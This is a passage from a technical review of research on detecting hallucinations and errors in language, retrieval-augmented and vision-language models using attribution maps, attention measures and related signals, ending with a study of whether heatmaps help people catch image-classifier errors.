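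Testing every keyword twice takes many runs of the model. Tong and colleagues reduced the number of runs by using attention or gradients to choose which keywords to test, which lowered the AUROC by at most 0.006 on these five tests. An attribution map that detects hallucinations poorly can thus still help to choose which keywords to test.

### Four kinds of hallucination

Tong and colleagues use the same framework to distinguish four kinds of error. Each percentage is the share of a dataset's errors that they assigned to that kind.

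| Kind of error | What goes wrong | ScientistQA, known facts | TriviaQA | GSM8K | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge deficit | The model lacks the fact and stays unsure even with the right association | 15% | 37% | 21% | 24% |
| Wrong knowledge | The model has learned something false and is sure of it | 0% | 48% | 7% | 9% |
| Context distraction | The model knows the fact, but the wording activates a competing association | 57% | 11% | 47% | 57% |
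| Unstable inference | Several associations are about equally strong, so small changes alter the answer | 26% | 2% | 20% | 10% |

The musician question is a case of context distraction, for which keyword removal should work best. Uncertainty should better detect errors caused by missing knowledge or unstable inference. Detecting errors caused by wrong knowledge requires an outside source, because if a model has learned with high confidence that Sydney is Australia's capital, its uncertainty will be low and there will be no misleading keyword to find.

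The detector's results don't match this account well. Keyword removal had its highest AUROC on TriviaQA, where context distraction caused only 11% of the errors, and its lowest on GSM8K, where context distraction caused 47%. Tong and colleagues caution that they classified errors by different rules on different datasets, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable. But the TriviaQA result suggests that the detector responds to other things besides recovery from a misleading keyword, perhaps including the model's confidence.

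### From relevance scores to a detector

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program finds relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. The model should then base its answer on the passages, but it may ignore or misread them. Hu, He and colleagues (2024), in *LRP4RAG*, use layer-wise relevance propagation to detect such failures:

1. For each token of the answer, take the model's score for that token and pass it back through the network to the passages.
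2. Add up the relevance of the pieces of each word, which gives one number per word of the passages.
3. Compress this sequence of numbers to a fixed length.
4. Train a classifier to recognise hallucinations from the result.

Another version needs no training. It averages the relevance within each sentence and treats the top 20% as the evidence the model used. A language model also picks the most important sentences, then checks whether the two selections agree with each other and with the answer, and gives a verdict.

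The passages had more relevance on average for sound answers than for hallucinations, as the idea of source reliance predicts. Hu and colleagues first tried a rule based on this difference that flags an answer if its average relevance falls below a threshold. The table compares the accuracy of this rule with that of other detectors on 989 answers from each of two Llama models. The answers come from RAGTruth, a collection of model answers in which people marked the hallucinations.

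| Detector | Llama-7B | Llama-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict for every answer | 51.6% | 59.7% |
| Relevance threshold, best setting | 60.2% | 59.4% |
| Support vector machine trained on relevance | 69.2% | 63.6% |
| Recurrent network trained on relevance | 58.8% | 69.9% |
| Llama-7B trained to judge the text | 61.6% | 64.9% |
| Relevance plus a language model's checks | 73.4% | 71.7% |

For Llama-13B, the threshold did no better than labeling every answer as free of hallucination. The trained classifiers did better, but the best type for one model performed poorly on the other. The version that uses a language model scored highest on both, but it also takes the answer and the passages as input, so its accuracy doesn't show how much the relevance scores contributed. The comparison with confidence is hard to interpret because the paper lists identical scores for the perplexity baseline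 on both models.

Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph*, argue that scores for whole answers contain too much noise from words that only connect ideas. They divide the passages and the answer into fragments and keep only words that carry meaning, such as nouns, verbs and negations. They then build a graph by linking each fragment of the answer to the earlier fragments most relevant to it. In this graph, hallucinated fragments tend to depend more on the model's earlier words than on the passages.

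A small language model then reads each fragment with the fragments linked to it and judges whether the linked fragments support it. If too many fragments are judged unsupported, the whole answer counts as a hallucination. On RAGTruth, this method had an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 76.6% for Llama-7B and 81.8% for Llama-13B, while the best version of LRP4RAG scored 73.5% and 75.9%. These scores measure how well the methods identify sound answers, and calling all 989 answers sound would give about 65% and 75%.

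The small model had already been trained to classify whether one text supports another, so it may have detected many hallucinations from the wording alone. The detector worked best with 15 linked fragments and worse with only the one or two with the highest relevance. One could test what the attributions contribute by giving the same model 15 fragments chosen by ordinary text similarity.

### Sorting attributions by part of speech

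A model can predict a word like "of" from grammar, so low reliance on the retrieved passages is normal for such a word but suspicious for a name or a number. *TPA* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) therefore sorts attributions by part of speech. It divides the probability of each output token among seven sources: the question, the retrieved passages, the earlier words of the answer, the current token, the token's initial vector, the feed-forward layers (where models are thought to store much of their knowledge) and the final normalisation step.

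The method computes a provisional probability for the chosen token before and after each component of the network. If an attention block raises the probability of "1867" from 0.10 to 0.40, its contribution is 0.30. If the block has a single attention head, with 80% of its attention on the retrieved passages, the passages get 0.24 of that. With several heads, the method first divides the 0.30 among them according to how strongly each head promotes the token. Summed over all the components, the seven contributions add up exactly to the token's final probability.

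TPA then averages each of the 7 contributions separately for 18 parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs. Lu and colleagues train a classifier made of decision trees on the resulting 126 numbers per answer. On RAGTruth, its AUROC ranged from 0.787 to 0.910 across five models. It beat the best competing detector by about 0.02 to 0.07 on four of them and was slightly behind on Llama 3 8B. Separating the parts of speech improved the F1 score by 1.8 to 4.6 percentage points over a version that averaged all words together. The results on a smaller dataset, Dolly, are less reliable, since the AUROC listed for one competing method is an impossible value below zero.

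Because the contributions add up to the probability, the classifier also receives the model's confidence. Lu and colleagues see this as an advantage, since low probability is a warning sign. But the comparison with other detectors therefore doesn't isolate the value of the attributions. A suitable baseline would be a classifier trained on the average token probability for each part of speech. The division among passages, question and earlier words also has the weaknesses of attention weights.

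### Groundedness in clinical summaries

A much simpler score sometimes does nearly as well as more elaborate ones. Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Abstention*, tested one on summaries of radiology reports and of conversations between doctors and patients. For each output token, they averaged the attention weights over all layers and heads, then added them up within each source sentence. The token's groundedness is the largest of these sums, so a low score means that no single source sentence received much attention. To score each summary sentence, they took either the average or the maximum of its tokens' scores.

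The comparison method used a separate language model to measure how similar each summary sentence was to the closest source sentence. An AI judge rated about 38% of the summary sentences as unfaithful, meaning that the source didn't fully support them. The table gives the AUROC for detecting these sentences.

| Score | HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B (medical model) | Qwen3-8B (general model) |
|---|---|---|
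| Groundedness, average over tokens | 0.767 | 0.518 |
| Groundedness, maximum over tokens | 0.727 | 0.586 |
| Similarity to the closest source sentence | 0.764 | 0.697 |

Groundedness matched text similarity for the medical model but was clearly worse for the general model. Text similarity requires no access to the summarising model. Yan and colleagues report results for whichever way of combining the scores worked better for each model (0.767 and 0.586), but someone using a new model wouldn't know in advance which to choose. They didn't compare groundedness with token probabilities.

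Even so, the score could be useful with the medical model. Withholding the 20% of sentences with the lowest groundedness raised the share of faithful sentences from 61.7% to 72.6%. This implies that about 490 of the 600 withheld sentences were unfaithful, and that about 660 unfaithful sentences remained.

Yan and colleagues suggest that medical training gave the first model more orderly attention. That is possible, but the two models also come from different generations of the Qwen family. The general model's attention did identify sources well, matching an AI judge's choice of source sentences with an F1 score of 92% on radiology reports and 88% on conversations. Finding the sentence a claim came from is evidently easier than telling whether the claim represents it correctly. Among the medical model's sentences with correctly identified sources, 37% were still unfaithful.

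### When the error comes from the context

Measuring source reliance can't detect errors that come from the source itself. Suppose a shop has cut its return period from 30 days to 14, but the search program retrieves the old policy. If a model copies "30 days" from that passage, a faithful map will put nearly all the attribution on the passage, and the answer will score high on every measure of source reliance. A detector would be more likely to flag a model that ignored the passage and correctly answered "14 days" from its training.

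The benchmarks above largely exclude this problem. Lu and colleagues define a hallucination as content inconsistent with the retrieved passages and assume that the passages are relevant and correct. By that definition, "30 days" isn't a hallucination, so a detector that works as intended may still leave an answer that misleads the customer unflagged.

*Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) uses attribution to the context to explain errors rather than detect them. The method traces a statement back through a conversation between a user, a model and the tools the model calls. When the statement is wrong, the trace is meant to find the earlier text that prompted it or passed it on. This assumes that many errors have a traceable origin in the context. Tang and colleagues warn that such a trace doesn't prove a statement true, complete or safe to act on.

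In Tokengeist's main example, an airline's automated assistant tells a customer that travel insurance will provide a full refund. An ordinary attribution map highlights the previous message, which confirms the cancellation but doesn't mention insurance. Tokengeist starts from the assistant's statement, finds the earlier messages with the highest attribution, and repeats the process for each one the model wrote. This leads to an earlier decision about eligibility, then to the customer's medical reason for cancelling and the insurance entry in the booking record.

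Tang and colleagues tested the method on 685 conversations, using reference traces produced by language models. On one of the two sets of conversations, tracing step by step found 87% of the original sources on average, compared with 18% for a single map. This matters for error detection because a model's earlier mistake becomes part of the context for its later answers. If the assistant had misjudged the customer's eligibility, its final statement would still follow from what it had said before, and a detector that counted the whole conversation as the source would rate the error as strongly supported.

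A model can also use a correct source and get the answer wrong. In an example from LRP4RAG, a model is asked for the oldest schools in California. The sentences with the most relevance include the two correct schools, but the model leaves them out of its answer. Measuring how much the model relied on the source does not reveal this kind of error, but a program that compares the answer with the source can detect the contradiction.

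### Fixed rules, trained classifiers and new data

A fixed rule defines a bad map in advance: diffuse attributions, little relevance on the passages, or no source sentence that stands out. These rules are easy to explain, but they were unreliable here. The entropy difference changed direction between topics, the relevance threshold failed for the larger Llama model, and groundedness was weak for the general-purpose summariser. The exception was the variation in attributions across ten sampled answers. RePPL's combined score had an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.86 on every pairing of three models and four datasets with the same settings throughout, although those settings were chosen partly by their results on the same datasets.

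Trained classifiers, like the learned detectors for driving systems, can also use patterns unrelated to agreement. With TPA, for example, a large contribution from the final normalisation step to the numbers in an answer was a sign of hallucination for Llama 2 7B but of a sound answer for Llama 2 13B. Lu and colleagues conclude that such signals are specific to each model. A classifier trained on the smaller model could therefore misjudge the larger model's answers, even though both belong to the same family.

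Most of these classifiers were tested on new answers from the same model and dataset they had learned from. Tong and colleagues gave keyword removal a harder test by training the detector on questions about scientists and applying it unchanged to questions about athletes, musicians and buildings. Its AUROC was 0.931, while three detectors based on internal states scored between 0.563 and 0.753. Both sets of questions offered two candidates and a few clues, so the result shows that the detector can handle new subjects, but it may not handle open questions. Tong and colleagues also trained and tested it separately for each model family, so a developer who switches to a new model may need a new set of labelled answers.

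## Does reliance on the image reveal hallucinated objects and wrong visual answers?

Vision-language models take a picture and a written instruction and reply in text. A caption's content should come from the picture, as a translation's should come from the source sentence, so a word that depends little on the picture is suspect. Most of the research concerns hallucinated objects, which are objects that the caption mentions but the picture doesn't contain. They are fairly easy to label because people have already listed the objects in large collections of photographs.

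### How a model writes a caption

A vision encoder divides the picture into patches and turns each patch into a vector. LLaVA-1.5, an open model that appears in many of these studies, uses 576 patches. A smaller network converts these vectors into the form that the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the image vectors, the instruction and the caption so far as one sequence. It computes a probability for every possible next token, picks a token, adds it to the sequence and starts again. Each word, such as "snow" in the caption "a wolf in the snow", can therefore come from the picture, from the earlier words or from both.

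The summed visual attention ratio (SVAR), which Jiang and colleagues proposed in 2025, measures how much attention goes to the picture at this step:

$$\text{SVAR}=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{l=5}^{18}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{i=1}^{N}a^{(l,h)}_{i}$$

Here $a^{(l,h)}_i$ is the weight that attention head h in layer l puts on image patch i when the model produces the word. Each head's weights over the whole sequence sum to 1, so the inner sum is the share of its attention that goes to the image. SVAR adds the average shares of 14 layers, which gives a number between 0 and 14, and a low number suggests that the word may be hallucinated. SVAR is close to source reliance, except that the instruction also takes a share of the attention. It doesn't depend on which part of the image the attention falls on. A related measure, the prelim attention score (PAS), adds up the attention on the earlier words of the caption,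 and a high total suggests that the word may be hallucinated.

### SVAR and a newer detector

Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared SVAR with their own detector, CADMP, in *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts*. In the caption test, three models each described 5,000 photographs. CHAIR, a program that matches the nouns in a caption to the objects annotated in the photograph, labelled the hallucinations. Two other tests, POPE and Pascal VOC, used questions about whether an object was present.

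CADMP ignores the total attention on the picture. In each layer it rescales the attention on the patches to sum to 1, which gives a distribution $p_l$, and measures how far this distribution moves from one layer to the next:

$$K_l=\sum_i p_l(i)\,\log\frac{p_l(i)}{p_{l-1}(i)}$$

This drift is zero if two neighbouring layers attend to the same patches in the same proportions. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the average drift in the middle layers was larger for hallucinated objects than for real ones.

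The second part of CADMP tests removal agreement. It takes the attention map from just before the largest drift, covers the 30% of the image with the most attention in grey, and runs the model again. If the probability of the word hardly falls, the word probably didn't depend on that part of the image. A small neural network receives the drift between every pair of layers, the word's probability before and after covering, and their difference. It learns from labelled examples which combinations of these values go with hallucinations.

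The table gives AUROCs. Output entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, serves as the confidence baseline.

| Test and model | Output entropy | SVAR | CADMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.726 | 0.809 | 0.874 |
| Captions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.654 | 0.742 | 0.826 |
| Captions, InternVL-2.5-4B | 0.624 | 0.825 | 0.871 |
| POPE, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.811 | 0.702 | 0.814 |
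| POPE, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.808 | 0.701 | 0.825 |
| POPE, InternVL-2.5-4B | 0.832 | 0.625 | 0.811 |
| Pascal VOC, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.858 | 0.859 | 0.949 |
| Pascal VOC, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.909 | 0.670 | 0.921 |
| Pascal VOC, InternVL-2.5-4B | 0.899 | 0.722 | 0.928 |

On captions, both attention-based detectors clearly beat the confidence baseline. On POPE, SVAR was well below it and CADMP was about level with it.

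Nearly all of CADMP's success on captions came from the drift. The drift alone reached AUROCs of 0.857, 0.803 and 0.863 on the three models, and adding the masking test raised these by about 0.01 to 0.02. Without the drift, the probabilities before and after masking reached only 0.728, 0.661 and 0.578. These AUROCs are close to those of output entropy for the first two models and lower for the third, so removal agreement seems to have added little information beyond the model's confidence.

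The drift also worked better with training. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, a rule based only on the largest drift had an AUROC of 0.727, compared with 0.880 for a classifier trained on the full sequence of layers. Like other trained detectors, CADMP did worse on new data. Wen, Chen and colleagues trained it on POPE and tested it on Pascal VOC, and vice versa. In five of the six cases, its AUROC was lower than that of output entropy, which needs no training. CADMP did better than output entropy at detecting wrong statements about how objects relate to each other, with an AUROC of 0.664 for the version trained on POPE, compared with 0.554.

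### Removing the region behind a wrong answer

*Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents EAGLE, a method that finds the parts of an image that led a model to produce a particular word. When the answer is wrong, EAGLE also tests whether removing the parts responsible corrects it.

EAGLE first cuts the picture into small regions, typically 64, that follow visible edges. It then looks for a set of regions S that is both sufficient and necessary for the word. A set is sufficient if the word stays probable when the model sees only S, and necessary if the word becomes improbable when the model sees everything except S. The objective adds the two:

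$$F(S)=\sum_{t\in T}p(y_t\mid S)+\sum_{t\in T}\big(1-p(y_t\mid V\setminus S)\big)$$

V is the whole picture and T is the set of tokens to explain. The instruction and the earlier words stay in place. Suppose the word "dog" has a probability of 0.7 when only the dog is visible and 0.2 when everything except the dog is visible. The dog then scores 0.7 + (1 − 0.2) = 1.5 out of a possible 2. If the word "dog" has a probability of 0.1 when only a patch of grass is visible and 0.8 when everything except that patch is visible, the patch scores 0.1 + (1 − 0.8) = 0.3.

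Testing every possible set would take too long, so EAGLE starts with no regions and repeatedly adds the one that raises the objective most. It still has to evaluate 2,080 sets for 64 regions, and explaining one word of a LLaVA-1.5 caption took nearly five minutes on average. SVAR uses attention weights that the model computes anyway.

EAGLE did better than competing methods on insertion and deletion tests, but it optimizes almost exactly what those tests measure. The pointing game provides more independent evidence. For LLaVA-1.5, the highest point of EAGLE's map fell inside the box around the named object for 81% of words, compared with 66% for the best competing method.

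Chen, Guo and colleagues then applied EAGLE to wrong answers on RePOPE, a version of POPE with corrected labels. When a model had wrongly answered "yes", they computed the map for "no" to find the regions that kept the model from answering correctly. They removed these regions step by step until the answer changed. The main measure was the share of wrong answers that could be corrected by removing at most 10% of the regions. EAGLE's share was higher than the best competing method's by 107% for LLaVA-1.5-7B, 109% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 106% for InternVL3.5-4B. EAGLE also removed less of the picture on average, an improvement of 73% to 83% over the best competitor.

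Individual cases show what misled the models. LLaVA-1.5 reported a snowboard because of a surfboard. InternVL3.5 missed a spoon partly hidden behind a fork, but recognised it once the head of the fork was removed. Qwen2.5-VL mistook a reflective surface for a mobile phone.

These results explain errors that are already known. Computing the map for the right answer requires knowing that answer, and Chen, Guo and colleagues leave automatic detection to future work. A changed answer would not be enough to identify an error, because removing the evidence for a right answer can also change it.

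The snowboard is also a difficult case for source reliance, because the model did base its answer on the picture. EAGLE measures how much a word depends on the picture by adding up how far the word's probability rises above its minimum as the regions appear one by one. A high value for the snowboard would faithfully reflect the model's reliance on the picture.

### A word count does nearly as well as SVAR

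Models tend to hallucinate more towards the end of a caption. In *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues at Princeton University (2026) examined how far detectors depend on this tendency. They had six open models describe 5,000 photographs. CHAIR labelled 15% to 26% of the mentioned objects as hallucinated, depending on the model.

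Their baseline counts the tokens before an object in the caption and scores later objects as more likely to be hallucinated. It uses neither the image nor the meaning of the words. The table compares its AUROC with those of output entropy and SVAR.

| Model | Output entropy | SVAR | Position in the caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.736 | 0.814 | 0.832 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.734 | 0.811 | 0.834 |
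| InstructBLIP-7B | 0.825 | 0.887 | 0.885 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.685 | 0.793 | 0.739 |
| InternVL2-8B | 0.658 | 0.810 | 0.770 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.673 | 0.762 | 0.722 |
| Average | 0.719 | 0.813 | 0.797 |

On average, SVAR beat the word count by only 0.016. It was slightly worse on the two LLaVA models and 0.04 to 0.05 better on Qwen3-VL, InternVL2 and Gemma 4. On two later models, Qwen3.5-9B and InternVL3.5-8B, its advantage was about 0.01 or less.

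Part of the explanation is that a longer caption can leave a smaller share of attention for the image, whether or not the next word is right. Suppose a model spread its attention evenly over 576 image patches, 40 instruction tokens and the caption so far. The image would get 576/626, or 92%, of the attention after 10 caption tokens, and 576/716, or 80%, after 100. Real attention is far from even, but the extra tokens can still lower SVAR.

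In one example, LLaVA-1.5-13B described a garage converted into a home office. The caption ended with a sink, a bowl, a cup, a bottle, a spoon and a television, all of which CHAIR labelled hallucinated. SVAR gave these late words high suspicion scores, correctly in this case. But in other captions, it tended to give the same object a higher suspicion score when the caption mentioned it again later.

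Chen, Yang and colleagues altered the captions to test whether an object's position in the caption itself affects the detectors. For objects mentioned in the fifth sentence or later, they deleted all the complete sentences before the mention and recomputed the scores. This moves the object forward but also removes the earlier content. In a second version, they replaced each earlier sentence with one of similar length that could describe almost any picture, such as "The overall composition of the image is quite balanced." This removes the earlier content but keeps the object in roughly the same place. Subtracting the second effect from the first leaves the effect of position.

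On LLaVA-1.5-13B, deleting the earlier sentences greatly lowered the hallucination risk that SVAR assigned to the objects. Position accounted for about 93% of this fall and for 98% of the fall in PAS. It accounted for 67% of the fall in GLSim and 20% in Contextual Lens, two detectors that compare the model's internal vector for a word with its vectors for the picture. Internal Confidence, which measures how well the word could be predicted from the image vectors alone, didn't change. The direct effect of position was smaller in Qwen3-VL, InternVL2 and Gemma 4.

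CHAIR makes mistakes that could have affected these results. For example, if a caption calls an empty park a great place for people to enjoy the sun, CHAIR counts "people" as a hallucination. Chen, Yang and colleagues therefore used a language model to filter out words that weren't meant to name objects in the picture, then repeated the analysis and found the same pattern.

### Replacing the picture with a blank one

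Chen, Yang and colleagues replaced each photograph with a plain grey image but kept the original caption and its labels. No object in the caption then has visual support, so a detector that checks the caption against the image should rate them all as suspicious and do no better than guessing.

Output entropy and Internal Confidence fell to about chance, and GLSim and Contextual Lens fell close to it on most models. SVAR and PAS barely declined on the two LLaVA models and InstructBLIP. A grey image has as many patches as a photograph, and the model still attends to them, so SVAR can still rank words by how much attention the patches receive, even though they contain nothing that could confirm or refute the caption.

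SVAR did get worse without the photograph on Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4. But it depended less on the photograph with the newer Qwen3.5-9B than with Qwen3-VL, so the problem doesn't necessarily go away in newer models.

Chen, Yang and colleagues also used the grey image to sort the hallucinations, attributing a hallucination to language if the model still predicted the hallucinated word without the photograph. On these cases, with LLaVA-1.5-13B, the five detectors that use internal signals beat those based on output probabilities by 0.12 to 0.24 AUPRC. For the remaining hallucinations, which depended on the photograph, the best detector of each kind performed about equally well.

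This fits the reasoning that source reliance should work best when the model invents an object from its own earlier words. But the word count also beat output probabilities on the language-based hallucinations, so a detector can do well on them without measuring reliance on the image.

### Describing the small objects first

Position in the caption might predict hallucination only because the model attends less to the picture as the caption grows. In that case, SVAR would measure the cause directly, and the word count would only correlate with it. Chen, Yang and colleagues suggest instead that errors come late because models usually describe large, obvious objects first and small ones, which are harder to recognise, later.

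They tested this by asking the models to describe the smallest and least obvious things in the picture first. This often made LLaVA-1.5-13B hallucinate much earlier in the caption. To keep the comparison fair, the main analysis covered only objects that appeared in the captions under both instructions. SVAR and PAS fell to near chance, and the word count did no better than output probabilities. SVAR and PAS also performed worse on the other models, though the drop was smaller on Qwen3-VL, InternVL2 and Gemma 4.

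For LLaVA-1.5-13B, then, low attention to the image was a useful warning only when the hard objects came last in the description. This matters because users often want something other than a standard description. A blind person, for example, might ask about small hazards on the floor.

The results of Wen, Chen and colleagues fit this account. SVAR beat output entropy on all three caption tests, where position varies. For yes/no questions, the answer comes first, so position can't help. SVAR did worse than output entropy on five of the six yes/no tests and matched it on the sixth.

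### What other signals add

Chen, Yang and colleagues got a more encouraging result from the Princeton data when they trained logistic regressions on position alone and then added the other detectors in groups. The table gives the AUPRC for LLaVA-1.5-13B, where guessing would score 0.23.

| Signals in the detector | AUPRC |
|---|---|
| Position | 0.51 |
| + SVAR and PAS | 0.53 |
| + GLSim and Contextual Lens | 0.61 |
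| + Internal Confidence | 0.66 |
| + output probabilities | 0.71 |

Compared with position alone, the full combination raised AUPRC by 0.20 and raised AUROC by 0.06, to 0.89. Almost all of the gain came from detectors that respond to the picture. But GLSim, Contextual Lens and Internal Confidence are not attribution maps. They test whether the picture contains something that matches the word, whereas an attribution map shows what contributed to the word. Even when added after all the other signals, the model's own probabilities improved detection by as much as Internal Confidence did.

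SVAR and PAS were more useful on other models. They improved substantially on position for Qwen3-VL, InternVL2 and Gemma 4, while output probabilities added less for these models. SVAR's strongest single result comes from a second collection of photographs, Objects365, where it reached an AUROC of 0.715 with Qwen3-VL, compared with about 0.57 for both position and output entropy. Attention to the picture must therefore have carried information about hallucinations that neither position nor output entropy contained. Because the combined detectors always included SVAR before output probabilities, they don't show how much SVAR would add to a detector that already used both position and confidence.

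### Looking at the right place and answering wrongly

SVAR ignores where in the picture the attention falls, so checking whether it falls on the relevant part might work better. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Seeing but Not Believing* using VisualCoT, a collection of questions about pictures in which people have marked the evidence for each answer. At each layer, they compared the average attention on patches inside and outside the marked evidence, separately for right and wrong answers.

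The early layers attended mostly to the question. The deeper layers attended far more to the marked evidence than to the rest of the picture, even when the answer was wrong. In one example, the model attended to the right part of the picture but named a "nano receiver" that appeared nowhere in it. Liu and colleagues suggest that the word "Logitech" prompted this answer, because the two terms often occur together in text. *MLLMs Know Where to Look* (2025), which Chen, Guo and colleagues cite, also used attention maps to examine whether models look at the wrong region when they answer wrongly, and found that they generally look at the right one.

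These are averages, so they don't rule out a smaller difference that a detector could use. Liu and colleagues measured how well attention locates the evidence, not how well it predicts errors. In the layers that located it best, attention weights separated evidence from other patches with an average AUROC between 0.79 and 0.85 across six models. Using the same maps to check answers would turn up many wrong answers with attention in the right place.

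Liu and colleagues then used the attention to improve the answers. They smoothed the map from the best layers and darkened the parts of the picture with little attention. With e for the smoothed attention at a pixel, scaled from 0 to 1, the new brightness is

$$I'=\big(\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,e\big)\,I$$

With α set to 0.5, a pixel that receives no attention keeps half its brightness. Showing models the altered pictures raised the share of exactly correct answers by an average of 5.67 percentage points across eight models and four sets of questions, most of them about text in documents and photographs.

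For the four LLaVA and InternVL models, the highlighting came from the attention of another model, Qwen2.5-VL, so their gains don't show that they had located the evidence themselves. But the four Qwen and Gemma models gained 5.5 points on average, which suggests that some models attend to the evidence without making full use of it.

If so, the attention map overstated how much the evidence contributed to the wrong answer. A more faithful map might have attributed the "nano receiver" answer largely to the word "Logitech" and little to the rest of the evidence. The finding is therefore stronger evidence against using attention maps to detect errors than against using attribution maps in general.

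### Errors that come from the picture itself

A map of how much a model relies on the image can't flag an error that the image itself caused. Zhang, Zhan and Wang (2026), in *When Visual Signals Mislead*, studied wrong statements about objects' properties, such as calling a denim jacket leather. A common explanation is that the model's language habits override what the image shows. If that were right, these errors should come with low reliance on the image.

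Three models each answered 3,597 yes/no questions about colours, materials and states, giving 10,791 answers in total. The correct answer was always "no". Each model received every question twice, with the real picture and with a plain grey image. The margin is the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no", measured each time. With the grey image, it shows what the model tends to answer from the words alone.

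Language habits predicted the errors poorly. The rank correlation between the grey-image margin and wrong answers was 0.18 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 0.07 for each of the other two models. The correlation for the real-picture margin was between 0.76 and 0.84. This higher correlation is largely built into the design, though Zhang and colleagues take it as evidence that the visual signal causes the errors. A model answers "yes" when its margin with the real picture is positive, and every "yes" in this set is wrong. The weak correlation with the grey-image margin is more informative.

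Results also differed between colours and materials. Colour words with a higher grey-image margin had more wrong answers (a correlation of 0.42 across 49 words), so language habits may contribute to errors about colour. The correlation for materials was 0.03. Zhang and colleagues tried to correct the answers by subtracting a multiple of the grey-image margin. This cut wrong "yes" answers about colour by 11 to 17 percentage points, partly because the models answered "yes" less often overall. It made no difference on materials for Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3.5.

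Retraining gives better evidence that errors about materials have a visual cause. Qwen2.5-VL-3B wrongly answered "yes" to 44% of questions about rubber and 42% of those about paper. Zhang and colleagues trained a small add-on to the visual part of the model for each of six materials with high error rates. The average rate of wrong "yes" answers for these materials fell from 38% to 24% for Qwen2.5-VL, from 45% to 33% for InternVL3.5 and from 34% to 27% for LLaVA-1.5. Some of the other apparent errors were due to the labels. Of 20 objects that the model had supposedly mistaken for steel, 18 looked metallic.

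Zhang and colleagues didn't compute attribution maps for these answers. But if a model identifies a surface as paper because of how it looks, a faithful map should show strong reliance on the picture and highlight the right object. The wrong answer would then pass both checks, which is the general objection to treating good agreement as a sign of correctness.

Hallucinated objects can have visual causes too. In *Beyond Language Priors*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reduced a model's average accuracy on POPE from 84.2% to between 73.9% and 82.2% by adding noise to the images, lowering their resolution or using a weaker vision encoder. A stronger encoder raised it to 86.4%.

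They also compared the shape of Grad-CAM heatmaps for 500 wrong and 500 right answers from LLaVA-1.5 about whether an object was present. When the model missed an object that was present, the map was more spread out than for right answers, with 5.1% higher entropy. When the model reported an object that was absent, the map was more concentrated, with 6.2% lower entropy.

Whether high or low entropy is suspicious depends on whether the object is present, which is the very thing in question. A detector could use the model's answer instead, but this may not help. In an invented example, every "yes" has a map entropy of 0.80 and every "no" has one of 0.85, whether the answer is right or wrong. Wrong answers then have 6.3% higher entropy than right ones when the object is present, because the wrong answer is "no", and 5.9% lower entropy when it is absent, because the wrong answer is "yes". These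 differences are close to the ones that Xu, Zhu and colleagues found, yet the maps in the example contain no information about errors beyond the answer itself. Showing that the maps help would require comparing right and wrong "yes" answers with each other, and doing the same for "no".

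## Do people catch more errors when they see the map?

We can't tell how well people use a heatmap from how much information it contains. An automatic detector reduces each map to a score and applies the same rule every time, while a person judges whether the picture, label and map fit together. The person may do better, because someone who knows what a moped looks like can see that a map has missed it without needing an outline. But a neat patch of red on a dog's head may also persuade someone that the breed is right, even though the map for a wrong breed might highlight the same head.

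A fair test gives two groups the same information, including the model's confidence, and shows the map to only one of them. It also has to measure separately how often people reject wrong outputs and how often they accept right ones, because someone who accepts every output will have high overall accuracy whenever the model does.

### Photographs of objects and dogs

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested this online with 320 people. Each person judged whether an image classifier, ResNet-34, had correctly labelled each of 30 photographs. Half the participants saw everyday objects and animals from ImageNet, and the other half saw dogs drawn from 120 breeds. Everyone got a short definition of the label, three typical photographs of that class and the classifier's confidence.

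One group saw nothing more. A second group also saw an attribution map from Grad-CAM, and a third saw one from extremal perturbation, which searches for the pixels that best support the label. A fourth saw a heatmap from a separate program that marks the most eye-catching object without using the classifier. A fifth saw the three training photographs of the predicted class most similar to the photograph being judged. The table gives the results for unaltered photographs, half of them correctly labelled.

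| Shown besides the confidence score | ImageNet, right labels accepted | ImageNet, wrong labels rejected | Dogs, right labels accepted | Dogs, wrong labels rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.6% | 60.8% | 75.1% | 41.7% |
| Grad-CAM map | 89.1% | 59.4% | 77.9% | 39.5% |
| Extremal perturbation map | 86.7% | 60.3% | 79.0% | 32.5% |
| Map of the eye-catching object | 83.8% | 60.4% | 71.2% | 46.2% |
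| Three similar photographs | 89.3% | 63.3% | 79.6% | 33.0% |

Neither attribution map helped people catch errors. On ImageNet, the Grad-CAM group caught 1.4 percentage points fewer errors than the group shown only the confidence score. Each figure is based on about 300 judgements, so the difference could easily be due to chance. People did just as well with the heatmap that ignored the classifier as with the real attribution maps.

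On dogs, every group rejected fewer than half of the wrong labels, but they also accepted most of the right ones, so their overall accuracy wasn't necessarily below chance. People without a map accepted 75% of the right labels and 58% of the wrong ones. People shown extremal perturbation maps accepted 79% of the right labels and 68% of the wrong ones, so they were worse at telling the two apart.

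Maps would be most useful when the model is confidently wrong, because its confidence score doesn't flag the error. In each image set, Nguyen and colleagues included 50 photographs that the model misclassified with a confidence of at least 0.8. On ImageNet, people caught 43% of these errors without a map, 40% with Grad-CAM and 37% with extremal perturbation. On dogs, they caught 26%, 20% and 15% respectively. Each figure is based on only about 100 judgements, so the differences are uncertain, but there is no sign that maps help people catch these errors.

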